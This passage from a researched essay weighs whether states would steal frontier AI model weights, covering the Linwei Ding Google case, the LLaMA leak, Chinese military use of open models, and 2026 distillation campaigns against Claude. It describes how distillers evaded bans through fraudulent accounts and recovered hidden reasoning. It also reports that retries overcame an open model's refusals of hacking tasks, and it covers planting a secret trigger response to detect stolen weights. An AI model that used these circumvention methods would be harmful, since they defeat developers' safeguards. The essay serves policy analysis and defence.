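Critics find the line self-serving. Snowden's documents showed that the NSA had targeted the Brazilian state oil company Petrobras and the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The US government cited security and economic stability, but outsiders can't check what it did with the information. Intelligence can also help a company without being shared with it. In 1994, according to later press reports, American intelligence learned that Airbus was offering bribes for a Saudi contract worth about $6 billion. Washington complained to the Saudis, and Boeing and McDonnell Douglas won the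 business. James Woolsey, who was CIA director in 1994, defended such spying in 2000 by saying that European companies paid bribes. There is no public case in which an American agency gave a stolen design to an American manufacturer, which gives the official position some support but doesn't prove it.

Several American allies have also permitted commercial espionage. Pierre Marion, who ran France's foreign intelligence service in the early 1980s, later said publicly that he had set up a unit to obtain the secrets of foreign companies, including American ones. In 2014 Robert Gates, a former CIA director and defence secretary, ranked France second only to China in this kind of theft. In 1996 testimony, the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, described economic spying by five unnamed allies. Most of this evidence is old, and much of it comes from American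 officials, but it suggests that commercial espionage isn't limited to communist states.

The American rule would give the developer of a frontier model almost no protection against theft, because it mainly restricts what a state does with stolen weights. A model that finds software flaws is clearly a national security target, so an American intelligence service could steal a Chinese one without breaking the rule, as long as it kept the weights away from American companies.

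### The pledge of September 2015

In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. The prosecutors alleged that one officer had stolen Westinghouse's designs for power-plant pipes while the company was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm, and that others had taken pricing information from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld. A competitor could make direct use of both. These were the first US charges against members of a foreign military for this kind of hacking.

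On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an agreement that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking to give its companies a competitive advantage. The leaders of the G20 countries endorsed the same principle that November. Because the pledge covered only hacking for commercial advantage, it did not restrict bribing employees or spying for reasons of state.

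The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that the intrusions it could see from Chinese groups had dropped from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the drop had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The indictments, Xi's campaign against corruption and a reorganisation of the army may all have contributed. FireEye may also have seen fewer intrusions because the hackers got better at hiding.

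The improvement didn't last, at least according to the United States. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month US prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and the firms that ran their networks, and alleged that the two had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China IP Law Update's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR’s 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026) reports that US trade officials have kept China on their priority watch list, with trade secrets among their concerns. The list also covers issues such as counterfeit goods and trademarks, so China's place on it is only weak evidence of hacking.

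The clearest case of a Chinese intelligence officer working for industry is that of Xu Yanjun, from the Ministry of State Security's branch in Jiangsu province. Rather than depend on hacking, he cultivated an engineer at GE Aviation to get details of its composite fan blades, which other makers of jet engines had struggled to copy. American agents lured Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him in 2018. A US jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. A Chinese state-owned company is trying to build such engines, so Xu, like the Stasi, had a customer for the information he sought.

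China denies that it steals commercial secrets, describes itself as a major victim of hacking and points to Snowden's disclosures as evidence of American hypocrisy. In October 2026 its commerce ministry attributed the country's progress in AI to long investment in research and said stolen trade secrets had nothing to do with it, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Research and theft could both have contributed. East Germany had both capable engineers and a large theft programme, and it gained most from theft where its engineers were strongest.

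### Linwei Ding and the Google files

The sanctions the ministry was responding to resulted from the best-known theft from an AI company. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He took more than 1,000 files this way between May 2022 and May 2023 without Google noticing.

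The files described the design of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its systems of graphics chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They contained no model weights, but some of the software would help a thief run stolen weights.

In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up developing software to speed up machine learning, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own Chinese start-up, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment programme, provided capital in exchange for 7 percent of Zhisuan. In a company document, Zhisuan cited experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

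Google caught Ding in December 2023 after he uploaded more files while in China. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, but did not mention the thousand files he had uploaded earlier. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Google later learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors there. Its camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days he was abroad. The FBI searched his home the day before his flight.

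Google took about 19 months to discover the first uploads, although it monitored file transfers and restricted access to these secrets. Other companies that rely on the same measures could also miss a theft. But retyping or pasting text into a notes program works only for documents, so a thief would have to take the hypothetical 2-terabyte model out by another route, where its size would make the theft easier to notice.

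To prove economic espionage, a more serious charge than theft, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that his act would benefit a foreign government. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes their evidence. Ding had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he would help China to have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". He had also quoted national AI policies to investors, and had allegedly intended to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and the design of AI chips.

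The defence argued that the files were personal notes and that Ding never used them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury Ding had "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did". The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone. But in January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

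In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions and let the other seven stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria had ruled before the trial that the law doesn't require a government to have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News, so prosecutors only had to prove intent, and they failed. He found no sign that any of Ding's Chinese colleagues had links to the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted to "make money off the Chinese government", according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

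On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervision afterward, and ordered him to repay nearly $190,000. Reports differ on the fine, which was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) and $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions.

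On the present record, the case is not an example of Chinese state espionage against AI companies, though people often cite it as one. Ding was an employee who saw a chance to get rich. No ministry placed an order for the secrets, as Biermann did with the Stasi, and no intelligence officer recruited him, as Xu tried to recruit the engineer at GE. In one way this is more worrying for developers, because a state that offers money, prestige and customers to anyone who brings home advanced technology may receive stolen secrets without asking for them. Such secrets can also reach a company first and an intelligence service later, if at all, which is the reverse of the order in the claim.

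The US government has continued to treat the theft as a matter between states. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists all five. The department had first used the law in February, against a Russian broker of hacking tools, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Beijing called the October sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures.

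## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and Chinese military research

Ding took documents from Google, but no weights. The best-known leak of weights is that of LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers, who had to apply individually and agree not to use them commercially. A week later, the weights had leaked and anyone could download them.

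### How the files got out

CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that somebody posted a download link for LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on Friday 3 March. The files were soon on BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. Somebody also asked Meta to add the link to its page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

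At two bytes per parameter, the largest of the four models takes up 130 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 17 minutes. On 10 March, within two weeks of Meta's announcement, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that let hobbyists run the smaller versions of the leaked model on ordinary computers at home.

Meta acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended how it released the model. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research. On 20 March, Meta complained to GitHub about a project that helped people download the files (*Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, 2023). GitHub applied the complaint to the project and its copies, 403 repositories in all.

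The complaint didn't remove the copies on BitTorrent, which has no central file to delete. An intelligence service that had already downloaded LLaMA would never have received a notice.

In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and accused the company of releasing the model without any meaningful assessment of the risks (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to track the copies, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own machines instead. This arrangement would have prevented the leak, because the researchers would never have held the file. Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat.

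Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. Any state that wanted LLaMA could have downloaded it that weekend. The leak is therefore good evidence for the second link of the claim, at least when somebody publishes the file.

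The LLaMA case is much weaker evidence about the other links. Nobody had to break into Meta, because it had given the weights to outsiders, any of whom could pass them on. The files were also small enough to run on modest hardware. And LLaMA wasn't the best model for long, if it ever was. It matched or beat GPT-3, a model from 2020, but OpenAI released the far stronger GPT-4 eleven days after the leak. In July Meta let almost anyone download a better successor, Llama 2, for free, so people who used the leaked files had a head start of about four and a half months.

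### ChatBIT

In June 2024 a Chinese defence journal published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. Two of its six authors worked at the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the others at two Beijing universities. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, made the story widely known that November. Many people have since cited it as proof that the Chinese military benefited from the leak.

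Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, say they started from LLaMA-13B. The news coverage is unclear about which version this was. Pomfret and Pang named "Llama 2 13B" and gave its release date as February 2023, but Llama 2 came out in July of that year. Another version of their report, in Pakistan Today, has "an earlier Llama 13B". Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, describes the model as based on Llama 2 but cites Meta's paper on the original LLaMA. The original is by far the most likely base, and it is the version that leaked.

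That still doesn't show that the team used a leaked copy. An academic could have applied to Meta for the weights, and neither the Reuters reporters nor Cheung established where the team got them. This kind of work also didn't require the leak, since by the time the paper appeared the team could have downloaded Llama 2 openly, as other Chinese military researchers did.

ChatBIT was meant to help analysts with open-source intelligence, which is information from public material such as news and journals. General chatbots kept making things up, so Zhang and colleagues collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on them. In their tests, ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on four standard measures than Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that other researchers had built from LLaMA.

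These measures count how many words and phrases in an answer match a reference answer, so a wrong answer that uses the right vocabulary can score well. A model trained on military questions can also be expected to beat a general one at them. The researchers' published comparison was with Vicuna, not GPT-4. The claim that ChatBIT outperformed models roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4 seems to rest on an earlier estimate of Vicuna's ability.

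Cheung gives an example in which ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna got it wrong. That is useful to an analyst, but a good search engine could have done the same.

The researchers hoped to extend ChatBIT to strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions. Pomfret and Pang couldn't confirm what it could do, and the researchers didn't say whether anyone had put it into service. The project had a grant from Beijing's natural science foundation, which also suggests it was academic research rather than a finished military system.

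Meta called any PLA use of its models "unauthorized" and contrary to its policy, which forbade military use and espionage. It could do little to enforce that policy. A Meta spokesperson added, in the statement carried by Pakistan Today, that a "single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Meta had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but "outdated" was fair, since the model was 16 months old when the paper appeared. The team had also used the second-smallest size.

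Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, dismissed the 100,000 records as "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is poor because fine-tuning starts from a model that has already had that training.

Fine-tuning can also take little computing power. Cheung describes how Chinese researchers adapt Llama with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For example, if one layer of a model contains a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, or 25 million numbers, LoRA might add two thin grids, one of 5,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 5,000. Their product is a correction for the whole layer, but the researchers train only 80,000 numbers, about 0.3 percent as many.

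### Military use of models that anyone can download

Other Chinese defence researchers worked with Llama 2, which they didn't need to steal. Cheung describes an experiment on jamming enemy radar in air combat at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker. Llama 2 chose the overall jamming settings, and a smaller learning program made the moment-to-moment adjustments. In simulation the combination scored about 25 to 31 percent higher. Researchers under Norinco, a state arms company, used the 70-billion-parameter version to explore making simulated troops behave more realistically in training exercises. Police researchers in Zhejiang province studied similar models for summarising reports and setting priorities.

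These papers show that military researchers will quickly try whatever capable model they can get. Cheung concludes that this work was improving China's defences, but papers about simulations can't establish that.

By 2025 the PLA had good Chinese models to choose from. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found procurement documents that pointed to the PLA adopting DeepSeek, whose developer publishes the weights. Chinese military experts wanted to use it throughout the chain from surveillance to command. Taipei Times (2025), based on Reuters reporting, is more cautious. Reuters couldn't verify all the tenders, but its review of tenders and patents found that PLA-linked organisations were seeking and using Huawei's Chinese-made AI chips.

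The Emerging Technology Observatory also reached a similar conclusion about the models in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published in April 2026. It described three years of PLA requests, including some for deploying models from DeepSeek, iFlytek and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen. Not all of these companies' models have public weights. The observatory was arguing for limits on chip sales to China, so it had a reason to emphasise the military connection, but the requests are the PLA's own documents.

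The observatory belongs to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* had examined thousands of earlier requests, in which the PLA sought software to combine data from many sensors, help commanders make decisions and help choose targets. The requests don't prove that anyone delivered a working system.

There is less evidence about intelligence work specifically. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for Recorded Future, judged it "very likely" that the PLA and China's defence industry had built intelligence tools on open-source and proprietary models, including foreign ones.

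The public record contains much less about armed forces outside China. On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report on ChatBIT, Meta announced that US national security agencies could use Llama, although its licence ruled out military applications, according to Fortune (2024). The imbalance probably reflects the available sources more than real differences between armed forces. Chinese officers publish papers and the PLA posts many of its tenders online, where American analysts look for them.

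This record supports the fourth link, since at least one major military wants language models for intelligence and command. But that military got them without a theft.

### How far behind the free models are

If a state can download a model nearly as good as the one it might steal, the theft is worth only the difference between the two. Banerjee suggests in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short list of possible motives, that another state might pay the thief $100 million or more for a frontier model's weights, but perhaps not if a free model is only a couple of months behind.

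Three sources estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, measured as the time since a closed model first reached the level of the best open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The third estimate is in *How far behind is open-source AI?* by yaroslavvb (2026).

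| Estimate by | Date | Ability | Open-weight models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The latest figure, from 16 October 2026, is for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The true gap may be somewhat wider than the general figures. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

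A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The four-month lag that Epoch AI found amounted to eight points on its index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The lag roughly limits how long a stolen model stays ahead of the free ones. If the lag is six and a half months and the thief needs two months to get the model working, a model stolen on its release day gives four and a half months of advantage. A model stolen three months after release gives only six weeks.

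Open-weight models also offer many of the other advantages a thief might want from stolen weights, including privacy. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few repeated attempts overcame the refusals. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. A long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

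These are strong reasons not to steal a released model to make money. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia lacks the chips to undercut OpenAI on price, and that selling access would risk exposure. A developer could train its model to give an unusual response to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on a foreign service it suspects of using stolen weights. Getting that response would be much stronger evidence of theft than a similar style of answer. A thief could try to remove the response by further training, but might not know it was there.

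### When a few months are worth stealing

Hacking is different because attackers are racing against defenders. AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders who get a new closed model first can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. An intelligence service that stole the model on its first day would take away that time. It could find the same flaws before they were fixed and keep using some of them for years, as happened with the NSA's tools.

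The value of the lag to a thief also depends on how much frontier models improved during it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. A thief who stole Mythos Preview that month would have gained far more than one who stole a model during a half-year of little progress, even if open-weight models caught up equally fast.

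But free models are already dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. An intelligence service that is satisfied with such attacks doesn't need to steal a model. Some state-linked hackers have simply used Claude through ordinary accounts.

The objection is weakest for models that their developers haven't released. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a thief who steals it at the start gains those three months on top of the lag. In the example above, the advantage grows from four and a half months to seven and a half. The measured lag is little guide to the advantage from stealing a model that the company never sells, because the measurements don't include such models.

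Banerjee considers a hypothetical unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster. A state that stole it and worked at that speed would do two and a half years of research in six months, enough to overtake a rival that had been well ahead. A thief would probably get less out of the model than its developer, because research also needs chips for experiments, but even doubling its research speed would help it more than a slightly better chatbot would.

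The models most worth stealing are the ones companies keep to themselves, which are also the easiest to guard because they can stay offline. This counts against the word "every" in the claim. Most services would have little reason to steal a released model, even though it is more exposed, and only a few could reach a well-guarded internal one.

China has even less reason than other states to steal a released model, because it can also use Chinese models whose weights aren't public. Alibaba, for example, offers Qwen3-Max only as an online service, according to Epoch AI's data. Russia or Iran would lose more than China if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights. The small gap also depends partly on how those companies keep up, and some have trained their models on the outputs of American ones.

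## Copying models through their outputs: the distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026

American companies and officials accuse several Chinese AI companies of sending well over 100 million requests to American models and training their own models on the answers. The accusations don't involve stolen weights, but they are the best evidence so far on the commercial half of the claim, because they suggest how far companies will go to copy a frontier model for use in their own products.

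### How distillation works

In distillation, the model that gives the answers is the teacher and the model that learns from them is the student. Suppose a company wants its model to write better software. It collects 100,000 programming tasks, sends them to the teacher through the ordinary paid interface and saves the answers. It then throws out bad answers, such as code that fails when run.

The company then fine-tunes the student on the teacher's answers. It gives the student a task and the start of the teacher's answer, and the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more likely. The usual penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the student assigned to the teacher's token. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is 2.3 when that probability is 10 percent and 0.22 when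 it is 80 percent. Over many thousands of answers, the student's writing becomes more like the teacher's.

The teacher can also grade several of the student's answers to the same question, and training then makes the student more likely to produce the kind that scores well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude for this grading. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for their customers.

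The copy is partial because the student learns only from the teacher's text, without access to the calculation behind it. If the teacher gave one word a 60 percent chance and another 30 percent, someone with the weights could read off both numbers, but a customer normally sees only the word the teacher picked. The student also learns most about the subjects the prompts covered, and a small student can't learn everything a large teacher can do. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, calls the benefits "very jagged", with massive gains in some skills, especially those for which a company has no training method of its own.

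Developers also hide some of the text that is most useful for copying a model. Current models write out their reasoning on hard problems before they answer, and a student model trained on that reasoning can learn the method as well as the answer. Customers now see only a summary of Claude's reasoning.

Still, what the student learns can extend beyond the subjects of the prompts, because general reasoning helps with nearly everything. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports from the company's own experiments that distillation can help a student reach dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the saved exchanges contain little about either subject.

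### The accusations, February to September 2026

OpenAI had complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026), it told the House of Representatives that DeepSeek had repeatedly tried to distil frontier models. OpenAI said most of the hostile activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia.

On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles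 of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The White House took up the complaint on 23 April in memorandum NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He planned to share intelligence about the campaigns with American companies and help them develop defences. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that these plans would frighten any Chinese laboratory. On 22 April, a House committee had advanced a bill to authorise sanctions for such copying, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

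In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign it knew of. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* puts the campaign at 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

The most detailed government accusation came on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in advisory AA26-251A: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy for developing AI. They also listed the American models each company had allegedly copied from, including 18 for Moonshot.

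Anthropic's report came out the same week. It covered seven Chinese companies, five of which were also in the advisory, and gave volumes for five of the seven. The volumes cover different periods, so the daily averages better show how intense each campaign was.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, more than | Average per day, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
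| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved to another. The June and September figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

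Not every exchange became a training example. Alibaba also used Claude to build its own research infrastructure, and Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. SenseTime, one of the two companies without a figure, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The totals are therefore a better measure of how heavily these companies used Claude than of how much they learned from it.

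On 30 September, OpenAI made its own accusation of wide-scale distillation against Moonshot, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

### Awareness is not direction

The agencies' advisory accuses companies rather than states, but says the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies claim awareness, not direction, and call even that only likely. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) finds no direct evidence in the advisory that the state directed or coordinated anything. CyberScoop paraphrases the agencies as saying that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice, which is a stronger claim than the quoted phrase.

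The agencies did not blame Beijing, though they had every reason to if they could, and they were specific about nearly everything else. Either they have no good evidence that Beijing directed the campaigns or they are keeping it secret. On the public record, the campaigns look like competing companies copying the market leaders, and nothing in that record resembles the orders that East German firms placed with the Stasi.

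Beijing denies wrongdoing. The Chinese embassy called the April memorandum "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in a state newspaper). None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment.

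The ministry's reply is partly right. Distillation is common, and American developers face lawsuits for training on other people's work without permission. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection. But the reply doesn't address the more serious part of the accusation, the use of false identities and stolen payment cards.

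Some evidence also comes from outside American companies and agencies. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic rivals. That makes the practice hard to dispute, though such documents can't confirm Anthropic's counts.

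American law may not treat these distillation campaigns as theft. The research institute LawAI argued that mass distillation probably doesn't steal trade secrets, because distillers receive the same kind of output as any customer. It added that the case would be different if distillers could get a model's full hidden reasoning, but it saw no evidence that they could. Anthropic has since reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered some of Claude's hidden reasoning, so their legal position may now be weaker.

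### How much distillation explains

If Chinese companies owed most of their progress to distillation, they would soon fall far behind once American companies improved their defences. Kratsios took roughly this view in the memorandum, warning that developers who build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, the memorandum also claims that the copies look comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks, at a fraction of the cost. Open-weight models trail closed ones by more on private tests than on public ones, which is consistent with this claim, but ordinary training on public test questions would also explain the difference.

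Others think distillation explains much less. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the charge that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Some of them pointed to the model's technical innovations. The agencies repeated the charge in September. Just Security notes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign helped, and that the benefit probably depends on how well a company can fit the data into its own training.

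The agencies called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of data acquired through distillation. The criticism is partly fair, but DeepSeek had itself said that the figure covered only the final training run. Most of the American models that the agencies listed for DeepSeek, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions. Versions of GPT-4 could have contributed to the original V3 and R1.

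The newsletter Interconnected suggests a more mundane motive for distillation. Chinese laboratories can't easily buy good training data at home, and one team that tried local vendors found the quality too poor to be worth the time. Distillation substitutes for the data that American developers can buy from vendors.

Distillation probably explains a meaningful part of these companies' progress in reasoning and coding, where they concentrated their requests, and much less of their progress in other areas. A company has to build a capable base model itself before that model can learn much from a stronger model's outputs. Computing power also matters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

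Whatever abilities the companies copied can spread to anyone able to download their models. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai set out to copy the hacking skills of American models, starting with Fable and switching to another American company's top model when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. An intelligence service in any country could download GLM-5.3 and get whatever skills the model gained this way without attacking, or even contacting, an American company. This is the closest case in the public record to every service getting a copy of a leading American model, though they would get only some of its abilities, not the model itself.

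### Could a state make money by selling a stolen model?

A state with stolen weights could offer paying customers the real model instead of a partial copy. Banerjee thinks this would be a poor business, and the economics mostly support that view.

The thief saves the cost of training, but the developer has already spent that money and can't get it back, so it doesn't limit how far the developer can cut its price. The two compete on the cost of running the model. Suppose the developer charges $25 per million tokens and spends $8 to produce them, while a thief with fewer and older chips spends $15. If the thief charged $20, the developer could drop to $14 and still make a profit, while the thief would lose money by matching that price.

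Serving customers would also take chips away from the thief's training, research and intelligence work, which a state short of chips would probably value more.

A public service would also let the developer test the model, for example by trying a secret passphrase planted in it, and a match would be hard to explain away. The thief's government would then face a diplomatic crisis over a product that may not be profitable. Banerjee adds that developers would tighten their security after a known theft, so a state that sold the model could lose its chance to steal the next one.

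These objections depend on an open market, but the Chinese market isn't open. If Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, it can't cut its prices there. The thief would instead have to beat other Chinese models, including free ones, and a stolen frontier model could do that for as long as it stayed more capable. People in China want American models enough to buy access from resellers on a grey market.

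Anthropic reports that in one ten-day period Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and displayed the answers as those of its own Kimi models. If that is true, a Chinese company has already sold an American model under its own brand, and its customers apparently didn't notice. With the weights, Moonshot could have done the same thing on its own computers without the fraudulent accounts, and nobody outside could have cut it off.

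The forwarding also exposed customers' material to Anthropic. One customer, probably linked to the PLA, had asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a single person, and that material was forwarded. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded requests in the same way, including some from a worker handling the data of a Russian defence agency. Armed forces and police have good reason to want a model that runs entirely within their own country, and they might pay well for one. Selling them a copied model would also be safer than selling it to the public, because the original developer couldn't test a model on a closed government network.

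But sales to the state's own agencies aren't really profit, because the money only moves from one part of the government to another. The state gains from the better work the agencies do with the model. A government could also gain from higher productivity at state-owned companies by letting them use a stolen model internally to write software or design chips, without ever selling it.

An unreleased model would be the most profitable to sell, since the developer has nothing equally good on the market. Banerjee accepts this exception but expects the developer to respond by releasing its best model and winning on price. That may not be an option for a developer that held the model back because it was dangerous, unless it accepted the danger. But a state that stole such a model would also have more valuable uses for it than selling chatbot subscriptions.

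### Weights compared with outputs

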